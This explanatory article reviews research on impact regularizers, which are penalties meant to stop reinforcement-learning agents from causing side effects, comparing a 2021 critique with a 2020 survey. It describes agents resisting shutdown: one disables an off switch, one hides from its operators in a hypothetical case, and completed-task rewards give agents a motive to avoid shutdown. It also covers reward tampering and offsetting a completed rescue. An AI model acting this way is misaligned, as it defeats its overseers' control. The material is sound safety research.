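# Problems with impact regularizers: the 2021 critique by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans and the 2020 survey of negative side effects

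## What is an impact regularizer, and what did the two papers examine?

An impact regularizer is a penalty that designers add to an AI agent's reward so that the agent changes the world no more than its task requires. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward for the state it reaches, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that earns as much reward as possible over time. The designer writes the reward function, and anything left out of it doesn't affect which policy earns the most reward. The penalty is meant to cover those omissions without the designer having to list them.

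In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe what can go wrong with such penalties. A few months earlier, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) surveyed the wider problem of negative side effects in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the task's intended effects. Impact regularizers are one of several remedies.

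The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room and rewards it only for that. A vase of water stands on the quickest path. The robot loses no reward by knocking the vase over, and going round it takes longer, so the best-scoring policy breaks the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify every possible disruption. Earlier AI researchers had met a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is that a description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

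Lindner and colleagues split the reward that a designer would ideally write into a task reward, R_task, which covers the job itself, and an environment reward, R_env, which covers how the agent should treat everything else, whatever the job. Designers are fairly good at specifying R_task because they built the agent for that job and have thought about it. They are much more likely to get R_env wrong, since it has to cover everything that could happen beyond the task.

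The case for using a penalty on change in place of R_env rests on an observation in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) that people have already arranged the places where they live and work to suit themselves. In the paper's example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vases on the way. The vases are intact because she has been walking round them. If the present state is already good by human standards, a large change to it is more likely to do harm than good, so a penalty on large changes is what Lindner and colleagues call a coarse approximation of R_env.

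It is coarse because the premise is only generally true. Shah and colleagues tested it in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids. In one of them, a toy train stops unless somebody gives it a fresh battery. Alice wanted the train to keep running, but the reward covered only the purple door. Two agents with penalties on change treated moving the battery as a side effect and let the train stop. A third agent inferred Alice's wishes from how it found the room (one battery gone, train running) and replaced the battery. In another gridworld, the third agent broke a vase that had never been near Alice's route, because finding it intact there was no evidence that she cared about it. Both penalties protected the vase.

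### The formula and its parts

Lindner and colleagues write the general form of an impact regularizer as follows, here with b_t for the baseline state at step t:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

s_t is the actual state of the world at step t. R_spec is the specified reward, which the designer wrote down and which contains whatever parts of R_task and R_env the designer managed to include. The formula subtracts a penalty from R_spec, and the designer has to choose each of the penalty's three components.

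The baseline b_t is the state that the actual state of the world is compared with. Designers usually use either the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, or the stepwise inaction baseline, which assumes the agent did nothing at the latest step only. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The penalty weight λ, which is zero or more, sets how much that number counts against the specified reward. If λ is zero, there is no penalty, and if it is high enough, the agent does best by not acting at all.

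The penalty is designed so that a large enough reward can outweigh it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare an agent that could break a vase to save a little time with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the time saved is worth 0.1, the omelette is worth 10, and either breakage adds 1 to the deviation. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, breaking the vase leaves the agent 0.9 worse off than walking around it, while making the omelette still brings a net 9. A strict ban on irreversible actions would have ruled out the omelette however much it was worth.

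### Three ways to measure deviation

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in the same paper, measures how much harder other states have become to reach, compared with the baseline. A state's reachability is a discount factor between 0 and 1, raised to the power of the number of steps in the best route to it. With a factor of 0.9, a state two steps away has reachability 0.81, and an unreachable state has reachability 0. The measure records any fall in each state's reachability relative to the baseline and averages the falls over all states. Earlier methods considered only whether the agent could get back to one particular state. Any irreversible act received the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was no larger than for breaking one. Under relative reachability, the penalty grows with each broken vase because more states become unreachable.

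Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, each a reward function separate from the task. The goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random and found that as few as five were enough in their gridworlds. They explain this by noting that a change that affects the agent's ability to achieve one goal often affects its ability to achieve others. Spilled paint, for example, hampers every goal that requires a clean floor, including goals nobody has written down.

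Krakovna and colleagues put both measures into one value-difference formula, which Lindner and colleagues take over:

d(s_t, b_t) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(b_t) − V_x(s_t))

Here each x is a source of value, V_x is how well placed the agent is with respect to x in a given state, w_x is a weight, and f determines which differences count. For relative reachability, each x is a state to be reached and f(z) = max(z, 0), so only losses count. For AUP, each x is an auxiliary goal and f(z) = |z|, so gains count too.

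For example, three auxiliary goals might have values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 at the baseline, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 after the agent acts. The agent has lost 0.3 on the first goal and gained 0.6 on the third. Averaging only the losses over the three goals gives a penalty of 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. Averaging the absolute differences gives (0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3, and most of that penalty is for the gain.

Readers who know AUP only from the 2021 critique could miss that it penalizes gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. Lindner and colleagues describe AUP in their prose as penalizing any change that reduces the agent's ability, although their definition a few lines earlier includes the absolute value. The omission matters because Turner and colleagues had a safety reason for counting gains. Suppose an agent's model predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. Hiding from them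 keeps it running, and a running agent can achieve more of its auxiliary goals than one that is switched off. Hiding is therefore a gain compared with the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to it, whereas AUP, at least in principle, penalizes it.

The third method, future tasks, uses a bonus instead of a penalty. It was introduced by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, and it rewards the agent for staying able to do later tasks that it could have done under the baseline. Each later task is to reach some goal state, and in the simplest version every state is equally likely to be the goal. Rewarding the agent for every later task it could do, without comparing to the baseline, would be dangerous because the agent would gain from keeping every option open, for instance by taking food away from a person who is about to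 eat it. The method therefore adds an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state, and gives the reward only once both agents have reached the goal.

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, the value of a future task is the discount factor raised to the number of steps the real or the imaginary agent needs to reach the goal, whichever is larger. If the real agent is three steps from the goal and the imaginary one is five, the reward is discounted by five steps, so the real agent gets nothing extra for being closer. If the real agent is seven steps away, the reward is discounted by two more steps. Only losses matter, as in relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues show that in deterministic worlds the two methods create the same incentives when they use the same baseline.

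### The critique and the survey

David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans, then at research institutions in Zurich, Martigny and Lausanne, presented their paper at SafeAI, an online workshop held on 8 February 2021 alongside the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) (*Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021*, 2021). They examined the baseline, the deviation measure and the penalty weight in turn, asked which difficulties existing methods had dealt with and which remained, and proposed directions for research. Despite the remaining difficulties, they ended by calling impact regularizers a promising idea.

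Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University, Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research wrote the survey for a broader audience. They wanted to sort negative side effects by their characteristics, explain why agents have trouble avoiding them, and compare remedies. They cover ten approaches, four of which belong to the family of penalties and bonuses described above. They first posted the survey on 24 August 2020 and last revised it on 18 October 2021. The version in the AAAI's *AI Magazine* appeared in 2021 and covers work from that year, so parts of the "2020 survey" are later than the critique. References below are to the magazine version.

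Neither paper reports experiments of its own. Lindner and colleagues reason from invented cases, such as a car on a highway and a chemical plant, and from earlier gridworld results. The survey draws more on incidents with real products. Any flaw that Lindner and colleagues derive from the formula exists wherever their assumptions hold, but neither paper measures how often it would matter in practice.

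The two groups also mean different things by a side effect. Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for the reward function. This excludes anything a perfect optimizer would avoid, such as accidents during learning. Saisubramanian and colleagues trace side effects to incomplete knowledge, because the agent's actions can affect things that its model of the world leaves out. They stress that this can happen even when the objective matches what the user wants. In Boston, for example, self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The objective was sound, since nobody wanted the cars to hit the birds, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward, startle the gulls and drive on. The developers later added it.

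An oracle with full knowledge of the street would have edged forward, so the seagull case does not count as a side effect under the 2021 definition. An impact regularizer would not have helped either, since startling the birds changes the environment and standing still does not. Another of the survey's examples satisfies both definitions. A self-driving car that minimizes travel time drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians, even under an optimal policy. Lindner and colleagues would place the fault in the reward and Saisubramanian and colleagues place it in the model, but the two diagnoses are nearly the same here, because the missing information is that people dislike being splashed. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, a later paper by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, made the emphasis on models explicit by defining negative side effects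 as "undesirable, unmodeled effects" of an agent's actions.

### Does the reward become the agent's goal?

The oracle in the 2021 definition keeps the analysis clean by separating faults in the reward from faults in the learning. It also focuses on agents that maximize their reward. Alex Turner, the first author of the AUP paper, came to think that trained systems do not work this way. In September 2021 he told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the approach does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether the aims a system acquires in training match the objective its designers trained it on.

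Turner made the case at length in 2022, in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* on his website, TurnTrout. In the training methods he considers, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, the training reinforces habits of recognizing trash, grabbing it and dropping it in, but it need not produce a robot that cares about the reward. Turner therefore advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are "safe to maximize". The essay does not discuss impact penalties, but the advice plainly covers them. He has since made the link himself in a note at the top of his earlier TurnTrout post on impact measures, where he calls the idea that reward functions specify goals a misconception.

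The objection also applies to the vase example. Suppose designers train a robot with a faultless penalty, and it learns to walk around vases. It may have learned to avoid disturbing things in general, or only to avoid tall shiny objects on the floors where it trained. Both earn the same reward in training, so the penalty doesn't determine which one the robot learns. A robot that learned only to avoid tall shiny objects might still knock over a stack of papers.

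Whether this objection applies depends on the kind of agent. Turner limits the 2022 argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behavior directly and do not plan with a model of the world. Some of the agents in *Conservative Agency* were planners that searched nine steps ahead for the actions with the highest penalized reward, so reward was their target by design. Others used a simple form of learning for which Turner and colleagues proved that the value estimates converge. Such proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which is feasible in a gridworld but, as Turner points out, not in the real world. The objection therefore does not undermine the gridworld results, but it casts doubt on whether they apply to large neural networks.

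The writer gwern disagreed, replying that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum. In a follow-up on TurnTrout, Turner withdrew his original argument that an agent early in training knows nothing of reward and so cannot begin to pursue it, because language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still holds that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings.

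Impact regularizers would work poorly on an agent that cared about the reward signal itself, because it could do better by tampering with the signal than by avoiding side effects such as broken vases. If Turner is right, a well-designed penalty is not enough to produce a cautious agent. The faults that Lindner and colleagues describe still matter, because a penalty that rewards the wrong behavior under perfect optimization is also a bad training signal.

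## What should an agent's effects be compared with?

An impact regularizer needs a baseline because the world changes whether or not the agent acts. The simplest baseline, the agent's starting state, doesn't account for this. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a gridworld modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each action, and a customer eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to get to another square. But an eaten dish is a change from the starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt on its way. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines both avoid it, because the customer also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

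Lindner and colleagues object to both of these baselines.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that for an agent driving a car on a highway, it would probably lead to a crash. The stepwise baseline has this problem throughout the journey, since it compares the agent's action at every step with doing nothing. The inaction baseline also has it if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving.

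If the baseline includes a crash, the penalty can miss damage the agent causes. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed this with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any point leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, as AUP does, the agent is also penalized for driving safely, because keeping the car on the road is a large departure from the baseline.

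Experts could write a policy they know to be safe and use it as the baseline. Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they regard the problem as unsolved for any task that needs continuous control. A policy that can keep a car on the road also does much of the job the designers wanted an agent to do.

Part of the disagreement is about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. In the future tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because an outcome the agent didn't cause isn't a side effect of its actions. That works for the sushi, but less well when the agent is already driving a car and letting go of the wheel would cause a crash. An older definition, from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, compares the world with one in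 which nobody ever deployed the agent, so a human would still be driving. But an agent can't simulate its own absence just by choosing a "do nothing" action.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

The second objection is to offsetting: with the inaction baseline, an agent may undo what its designers wanted done. In another of the gridworlds, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The designer gives the agent a single reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves the agent plenty of time to put the vase back afterwards.

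The inaction baseline is a world where nobody rescues the vase and it soon breaks, while in the actual world it is intact. Suppose relative reachability uses a discount factor of 0.99 and the agent would need three steps to bring about a broken vase. The broken-vase state has a reachability of 1 from the baseline, where the vase is already broken, and 0.99³, or about 0.97, from the actual state. The difference of 0.03 is small, and averaging over all states makes it smaller, but it recurs at every step. The agent has already received its reward of 50 and gets no further reward for keeping the vase intact. It therefore puts the vase back on the belt to break, because this returns the world to the baseline and ends the penalty.

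Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for moving the vase, in the same step that it earns the reward. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe beside the belt. The agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing, and putting the vase back would be a new change that ends with it broken, so the agent leaves it alone.

Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to how designers write rewards. Designers reward a sign that the task is complete and leave out the consequences that made it worth doing, because listing every consequence is impossible in all but simple tasks. But the reward in this example was especially poor. Krakovna told AXRP in May 2021 that in her first version the agent kept moving the vase off the belt and back on, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the grid so that the agent could never catch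 up with a vase it had put back. By the time of the interview, she was "less excited about this specific test case".

### An open front door

Sometimes an agent should undo what it has done. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

The inaction baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never opened the door. A broken vase therefore counts against the agent, which can avoid the penalty by closing the door. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent when it opens the door, provided that the penalty accounts for damage that happens later. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing it takes an extra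 step, so the agent leaves it open.

On AXRP, Krakovna went further and said that the stepwise baseline would penalize closing the door. Whether it does depends on the deviation measure. Take a single auxiliary goal, putting flowers in the vase, with a value of 1 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks. When the agent opens the door, the value falls from 1 in the baseline to 0, and any measure adds 1 to the penalty. When the agent closes the door, the baseline is an open door and a broken vase, with a value of 0, while the actual value is 1. The difference, baseline minus actual, is −1. A measure that counts only losses turns this into max(−1, 0) = 0. One that counts all change turns it into |−1| = 1. With the all-change measure, then, an agent that closes the door pays 2 in total and an agent that leaves it open pays 1. With the losses-only measure both pay 1, so the agent has no reason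 to close the door but no penalty for doing so. (A measure covering every state would add a little for the closed door, which takes a step to reopen.)

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a parked car that, once the agent has accelerated it, holds its speed if the agent does nothing. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, even if it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent gains nothing by braking. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with the car staying parked, so the agent has a reason to stop at the light. This works only because the car was parked at the start. If the agent had taken over at full speed, the inaction baseline would have included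 the collision too.

### How the baselines did in gridworlds

Krakovna had earlier favored the stepwise baseline because of experiments in the 2019 revision of the relative reachability paper. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes on each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The agent couldn't see the designer's true preferences, but the researchers used them to pick the best of eight penalty weights for each combination, so the results show each baseline at its best.

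Besides the sushi and vase gridworlds, a third had a box that the agent had to push aside, and the shortest route left the box permanently stuck in a corner. In a fourth, the agent could disable an off switch to keep running until it reached its goal. With relative reachability as the measure, the agents behaved as follows.

| Gridworld | Starting state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
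|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the sushi off the belt | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the sushi alone |
| Vase | Keeps the vase safe | Puts the vase back, except in one variant | Keeps the vase safe |
| Box | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable |
| Off switch | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch if only losses count | No result |

The variant that kept the vase safe under the inaction baseline counted only losses and ignored how many steps it takes to reach a state. The agent could still break the vase after rescuing it, so the rescue counted as no loss and the agent had no reason to offset it by breaking the vase. With the same variant, however, the agent disabled the off switch. Counting all changes stopped it from disabling the switch but made it offset the rescue again. With the inaction baseline, none of the measures tested, including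 AUP, produced the right behavior in all four gridworlds.

The stepwise baseline passed the three tests for which the paper has results, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because undoing an earlier effect was never the right thing to do in any of the gridworlds. The stepwise baseline removes every reason for offsetting, so this choice of tests could only favor it. A gridworld version of the front door example would have counted against it.

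### Can an agent offset only what it should?

By 2020 Krakovna had changed her mind. In the Vika post, she proposes keeping the inaction baseline and letting the task reward prevent harmful offsetting. Instead of rewarding the agent once for moving the vase, the designer rewards every state in which the vase is off the belt, so the agent loses reward if it puts the vase back. The task reward then covers everything the agent should do, including keeping the vase off the belt, and the penalty is left to cover what it shouldn't do.

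Lindner and colleagues give three reasons against this. First, the states that follow a task's completion can have side effects of their own, and a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent accept those side effects. Second, many tasks have no point of completion and give reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes a task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

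The objection about side effects applies in fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose a finished factory adds 5 to the penalty at every step just by existing, and its smoke adds another 0.5. A reward of 6 per step stops the agent from tearing the factory down. The agent will still fit a filter if the filter itself lowers its score by less than 0.5 per step, because the smoke is still penalized. It runs the factory and accepts the smoke only if there is no such filter. The shutdown objection is harder to answer because it applies whenever the agent finishes with time to spare.

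Krakovna's post also suggests, as a fallback, restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. This doesn't require any reward after the task is complete, and it handles both examples. The baseline restarts as soon as the vase is off the belt, so a safe vase becomes the default. On the way to the store, no reward arrives until the shopping is done, so the agent is still responsible for the open door. But the method assumes that rewards are rare. If a reward arrives at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline.

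On AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised a difficulty for any approach that relies on the task reward. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do all sorts of things, and no designer could list those consequences. Krakovna agreed this was hard, called the idea of resetting the baseline "a bit hacky", and said she had no good answer about which baseline is right.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a designer could use a causal graph, a diagram of which states bring about which others, to identify the consequences of the goal state. The baseline would stop the agent from interfering with those consequences and let it offset everything else. The intact vase is a consequence of taking it off the belt, so the agent must leave it alone. The open door helps the agent reach the store but doesn't result from its getting there, so the agent may close it. They acknowledge that the idea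 works only for tasks with a distinct goal state and that extending it to others is an open problem.

One of Filan's test cases exposes another gap. An agent builds a nuclear power plant, which causes pollution that the agent ought to clean up. The causal rule would protect both the electricity and the pollution, because both are consequences of the goal. Telling them apart takes information about what people want, as Krakovna suggested in the interview.

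Naiff and Goel (2023) propose a compromise in *Low-impact agency*. The agent chooses a plan for a limited number of steps and compares its effects with those of doing nothing over the same period, without trying to separate good offsetting from bad. Within that window the comparison works like the inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. Changes from before the window count as part of the current world. Naiff and Goel use this cut-off because reversing an old change can do severe harm, as people may have made decisions that depend on it. They expect bad offsetting over a short period to matter less. Harmful offsetting can still happen inside the window, since even a few steps could be long enough for the agent to put the vase back on the belt. Delayed effects that appear after the window aren't counted.

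### Looking ahead with rollouts

The stepwise baseline isolates only the effects of the agent's latest action, so on its own it misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall. Methods with a stepwise baseline therefore use rollouts. They simulate one future from the actual state and another from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in both, and compare the two.

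Turner and colleagues compared the two simulated futures at a single later moment, which misses any damage that comes after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead took a weighted average over the whole rollout:

RV_x(s_t) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V_x(s_{t+k})

Here V_x is the value of a state with respect to x, as before, s_{t+k} is the simulated state k steps ahead, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later. The value is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, and γ = 0.9. The rollout value is then 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. In the baseline rollout the vase survives and the value is 1, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.81 before the vase breaks.

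These simulations assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives misleading results for any action that needs a follow-up. In the simulation, an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing, so a harmless jump looks like a fall. They recommend developing other rollout policies, such as letting the simulated agent continue with its current policy.

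That would partly help in the front door example. An agent that plans to open the door and then close it would no longer be penalized for a broken vase that it is going to prevent. But once outside, an agent that reconsiders its plan still has nothing to gain by closing the door, because the stepwise baseline at that point includes the broken vase. Krakovna also notes, in a comment under her post, that a rollout of the agent's policy requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a prediction of what happens when the agent does nothing.

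### When every action changes the weather

The last objection to the baselines concerns chaotic environments, in which small disturbances grow into large differences. A robot that crosses a room stirs the air, and some weeks later the weather differs from what it would have been. With either baseline, the actual world becomes very different from the comparison world whatever action the agent takes. Every action therefore counts as a large impact, and the agent does best by doing nothing, which Lindner and colleagues call an inaction incentive. The designer can lower the penalty weight until the agent acts, but the penalty still can't distinguish a harmful side effect from chaotic drift, and at that weight it may be too weak to prevent harm.

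Lindner and colleagues add that the problem is serious only if ordinary actions set off the chaos. If moving about sets it off, the penalty makes the agent useless, but if only firing a weapon does, even a heavy penalty hardly hinders the agent's normal work.

The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. An agent with a crude model doesn't foresee that its steps will alter the weather, so it registers no deviation, whereas one with a powerful physics simulator does foresee the change and is penalized for it. Making the agent worse at prediction isn't a sensible fix, because it has to predict side effects to avoid them. Designers could describe the world more coarsely so that small differences disappear, but a change in the weather would show up in a coarse description too. A more advanced agent might also change how it represents the world, and the designers would then lose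 control over the level of detail.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing probabilities, and Lindner and colleagues take up the idea. The measure compares the probability distribution over states given the agent's actions, p(s_t | A), with the distribution given the baseline actions, p(s_t | B), rather than comparing two individual states. Each distribution averages over all the disturbances that don't come from the agent. Suppose the chance of rain on a given day is 30% whether or not a robot crosses the room. A comparison of single trajectories could find rain in one and sunshine in the other, while a comparison of probabilities finds 30% in both, and so no impact. If the agent seeded clouds and raised the chance to 90%, the comparison would show a clear difference. The averaging has to include disturbances that the agent could predict. Otherwise, a perfect predictor would give every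 outcome a probability of 0 or 1, and the measure would again compare two single trajectories.

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this. Naiff and Goel similarly wrote two years later that a measure of impact should cover only effects that are at least somewhat predictable. They still treated the comparison of probabilities as a proposal and reported no experiment with it.

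Averaging has a problem that Krakovna identified on AXRP while discussing interference. Suppose a customer comes in on 10% of days and eats the sushi. The agent should let the customer eat on those days and leave the sushi alone on the others. But it could instead turn the customer away every time and destroy the sushi on an equal number of other days. The sushi would still be gone on 10% of days, so an averaged measure that looks only at the sushi would give the agent no penalty. To catch this, the measure has to compare each day with what would have happened on that same day without the agent, and that comparison breaks down in a chaotic world. In a simulator, a designer can fix the random numbers and rerun the day without the agent. Krakovna did not know how to do the same in the real world.

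### Which baseline do researchers use now?

The stepwise baseline remained in use after the criticism. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* because it doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for one action and never penalizes doing nothing. They penalized only losses. Their gridworlds are based on an old Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

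A baseline of doing nothing can itself be unsafe. In one gridworld tested by Tong and colleagues, a vat with a person trapped inside stood on the shortest path to the goal. An agent with no impact penalty smashed the vat to save time, freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty, the agent left the vat intact and freed the person in only 0.3%. The person is also trapped in the baseline, so leaving them there incurs no penalty. When Tong and colleagues added a separate reward for benefiting others, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

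Inaction can also serve as a standard for judging agents, separate from any penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) classifies an agent's performance as beneficial or harmful by whether the outcome is better or worse than if nobody had deployed the agent. In the paper's examples, people keep improving the world without the agent, so the baseline is not static. Because the comparison measures how good the outcomes are rather than how different they are, an agent gains nothing by undoing its own useful work. But the comparison uses the designer's true preferences, which an impact regularizer is supposed to do without.

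## Which changes should be penalized, and how heavily?

A large change from the baseline can be an improvement. Lindner and colleagues argue that a deviation measure therefore needs some notion of value, meaning a judgment about which changes are bad. Without one, they say, the agent can behave badly whatever penalty weight the designer chooses.

### A chemical plant

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to output. Several reactions make the same product, but each leaves different waste. The designer penalizes the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant is idle. Some of the waste is toxic and some, such as oxygen, is harmless, but the penalty per kilogram is the same.

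The paper gives no figures, so suppose for illustration that both reactions earn 60 per ton of product, and that the toxic one releases 10 kg of waste per ton and the harmless one 30 kg. The toxic reaction then scores 60 − 10λ and the harmless one 60 − 30λ. The scores are equal at λ = 0 and the toxic reaction scores higher at every λ above 0, so no value of λ makes the agent prefer the harmless one. The toxic reaction's score falls to 0 at λ = 6, and beyond that the agent does best to stop the plant.

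A penalty on change can also prevent beneficial side effects. Suppose the agent finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while it makes its product. Lindner and colleagues think it should do so, but even a tiny penalty is enough to rule it out, because the specified reward doesn't count the removal. They concede that very good surprises may be unlikely.

The designer's loss depends on whether the measure counts gains as well as losses. A measure that counts only losses would not reward the removal, and would penalize it only if it closed off other options. AUP also counts gains, and Krakovna and colleagues warned that this can get in the way of desirable change. But counting gains also kept the agent from disabling its off switch in their gridworld, so the same feature discourages an agent from resisting shutdown and from doing good that nobody requested.

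### Would existing measures make the same mistake?

The example is a weaker objection to existing methods than it looks, because none of the three methods described earlier measures impact by the amount of waste. Relative reachability counts lost options. Toxic waste that kills the fish in a river makes every state with living fish unreachable, while oxygen mixes with the air and makes few states unreachable. Relative reachability would therefore probably penalize the harmless reaction less, and so would AUP if enough of its auxiliary goals depended on the river.

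The choice of deviation measure can contribute to a bad outcome, as in the off-switch result, which depended on which differences the measure counted. This is a counterexample to one view in 2021, that deviation measures were relatively uncontroversial because the available ones do similar things and nobody had traced an obviously bad outcome to them. More generally, counting lost options isn't the same as judging harm.

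Suppose a model describes the world by eleven yes-or-no facts. Ten of them record which way up ten stones lie, and the eleventh records whether the fish are alive. That makes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, all of them reachable at the baseline. Killing the fish puts half of the states out of reach, so relative reachability without discounting gives a penalty of 0.5. Setting the stones in concrete leaves only 2 states reachable and gives a penalty of 2,046 / 2,048, or almost 1. The penalty for the concrete is nearly twice the penalty for killing the fish because the model describes the stones in more detail.

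Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that people value some states much more than others. They suggested weighting each state and learning the weights from human feedback, but left this to future work. With suitable weights, the fish would count for more than the stones. But people would then have to judge how much each state matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The trouble with adding values

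Lindner and colleagues present this as a dilemma. A measure that doesn't account for value can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A designer can build value into the measure through the value functions V_x, but to work everywhere, those functions have to approximate the environment reward, R_env, over every state the agent might reach. Designers can get these functions wrong just as they can get R_env wrong, which brings back the original problem of specifying the reward correctly.

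The paper says AUP can separate positive from negative impact because the designer can choose its auxiliary goals. But choosing good goals only determines which changes count. AUP takes the absolute value of each difference, so it penalizes gains as much as equal losses. If a goal is to have as many fish in the river as possible, AUP gives the same penalty for halving the achievable number as for raising it by half. A measure that penalized only losses would separate the two. If it also rewarded gains, it would amount to an ordinary reward for fish, which is part of R_env.

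In the original AUP paper, Turner and colleagues speculated about an easier source of values but did not test it. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep what it learned about how achievable each goal is. When they later gave it a more ambitious task, AUP would penalize it for affecting vases, cleanliness or the widget equipment, and nobody would have to list the possible accidents. This would protect only things relevant to the earlier tasks.

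### One random goal in the Game of Life

The best evidence against the dilemma is an experiment in which nobody specified any values. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have, and a small disturbance can spread. SafeLife adds an agent that can move around and create or destroy cells. It has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

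The agent earned reward for building gray cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The grid also contained green cells, which did not affect the reward. Turner and colleagues scored side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the grid had developed undisturbed.

The researchers generated the auxiliary goal automatically. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a network to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each situation, and the last 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty. The schedule differed slightly for the harder tasks. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

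| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

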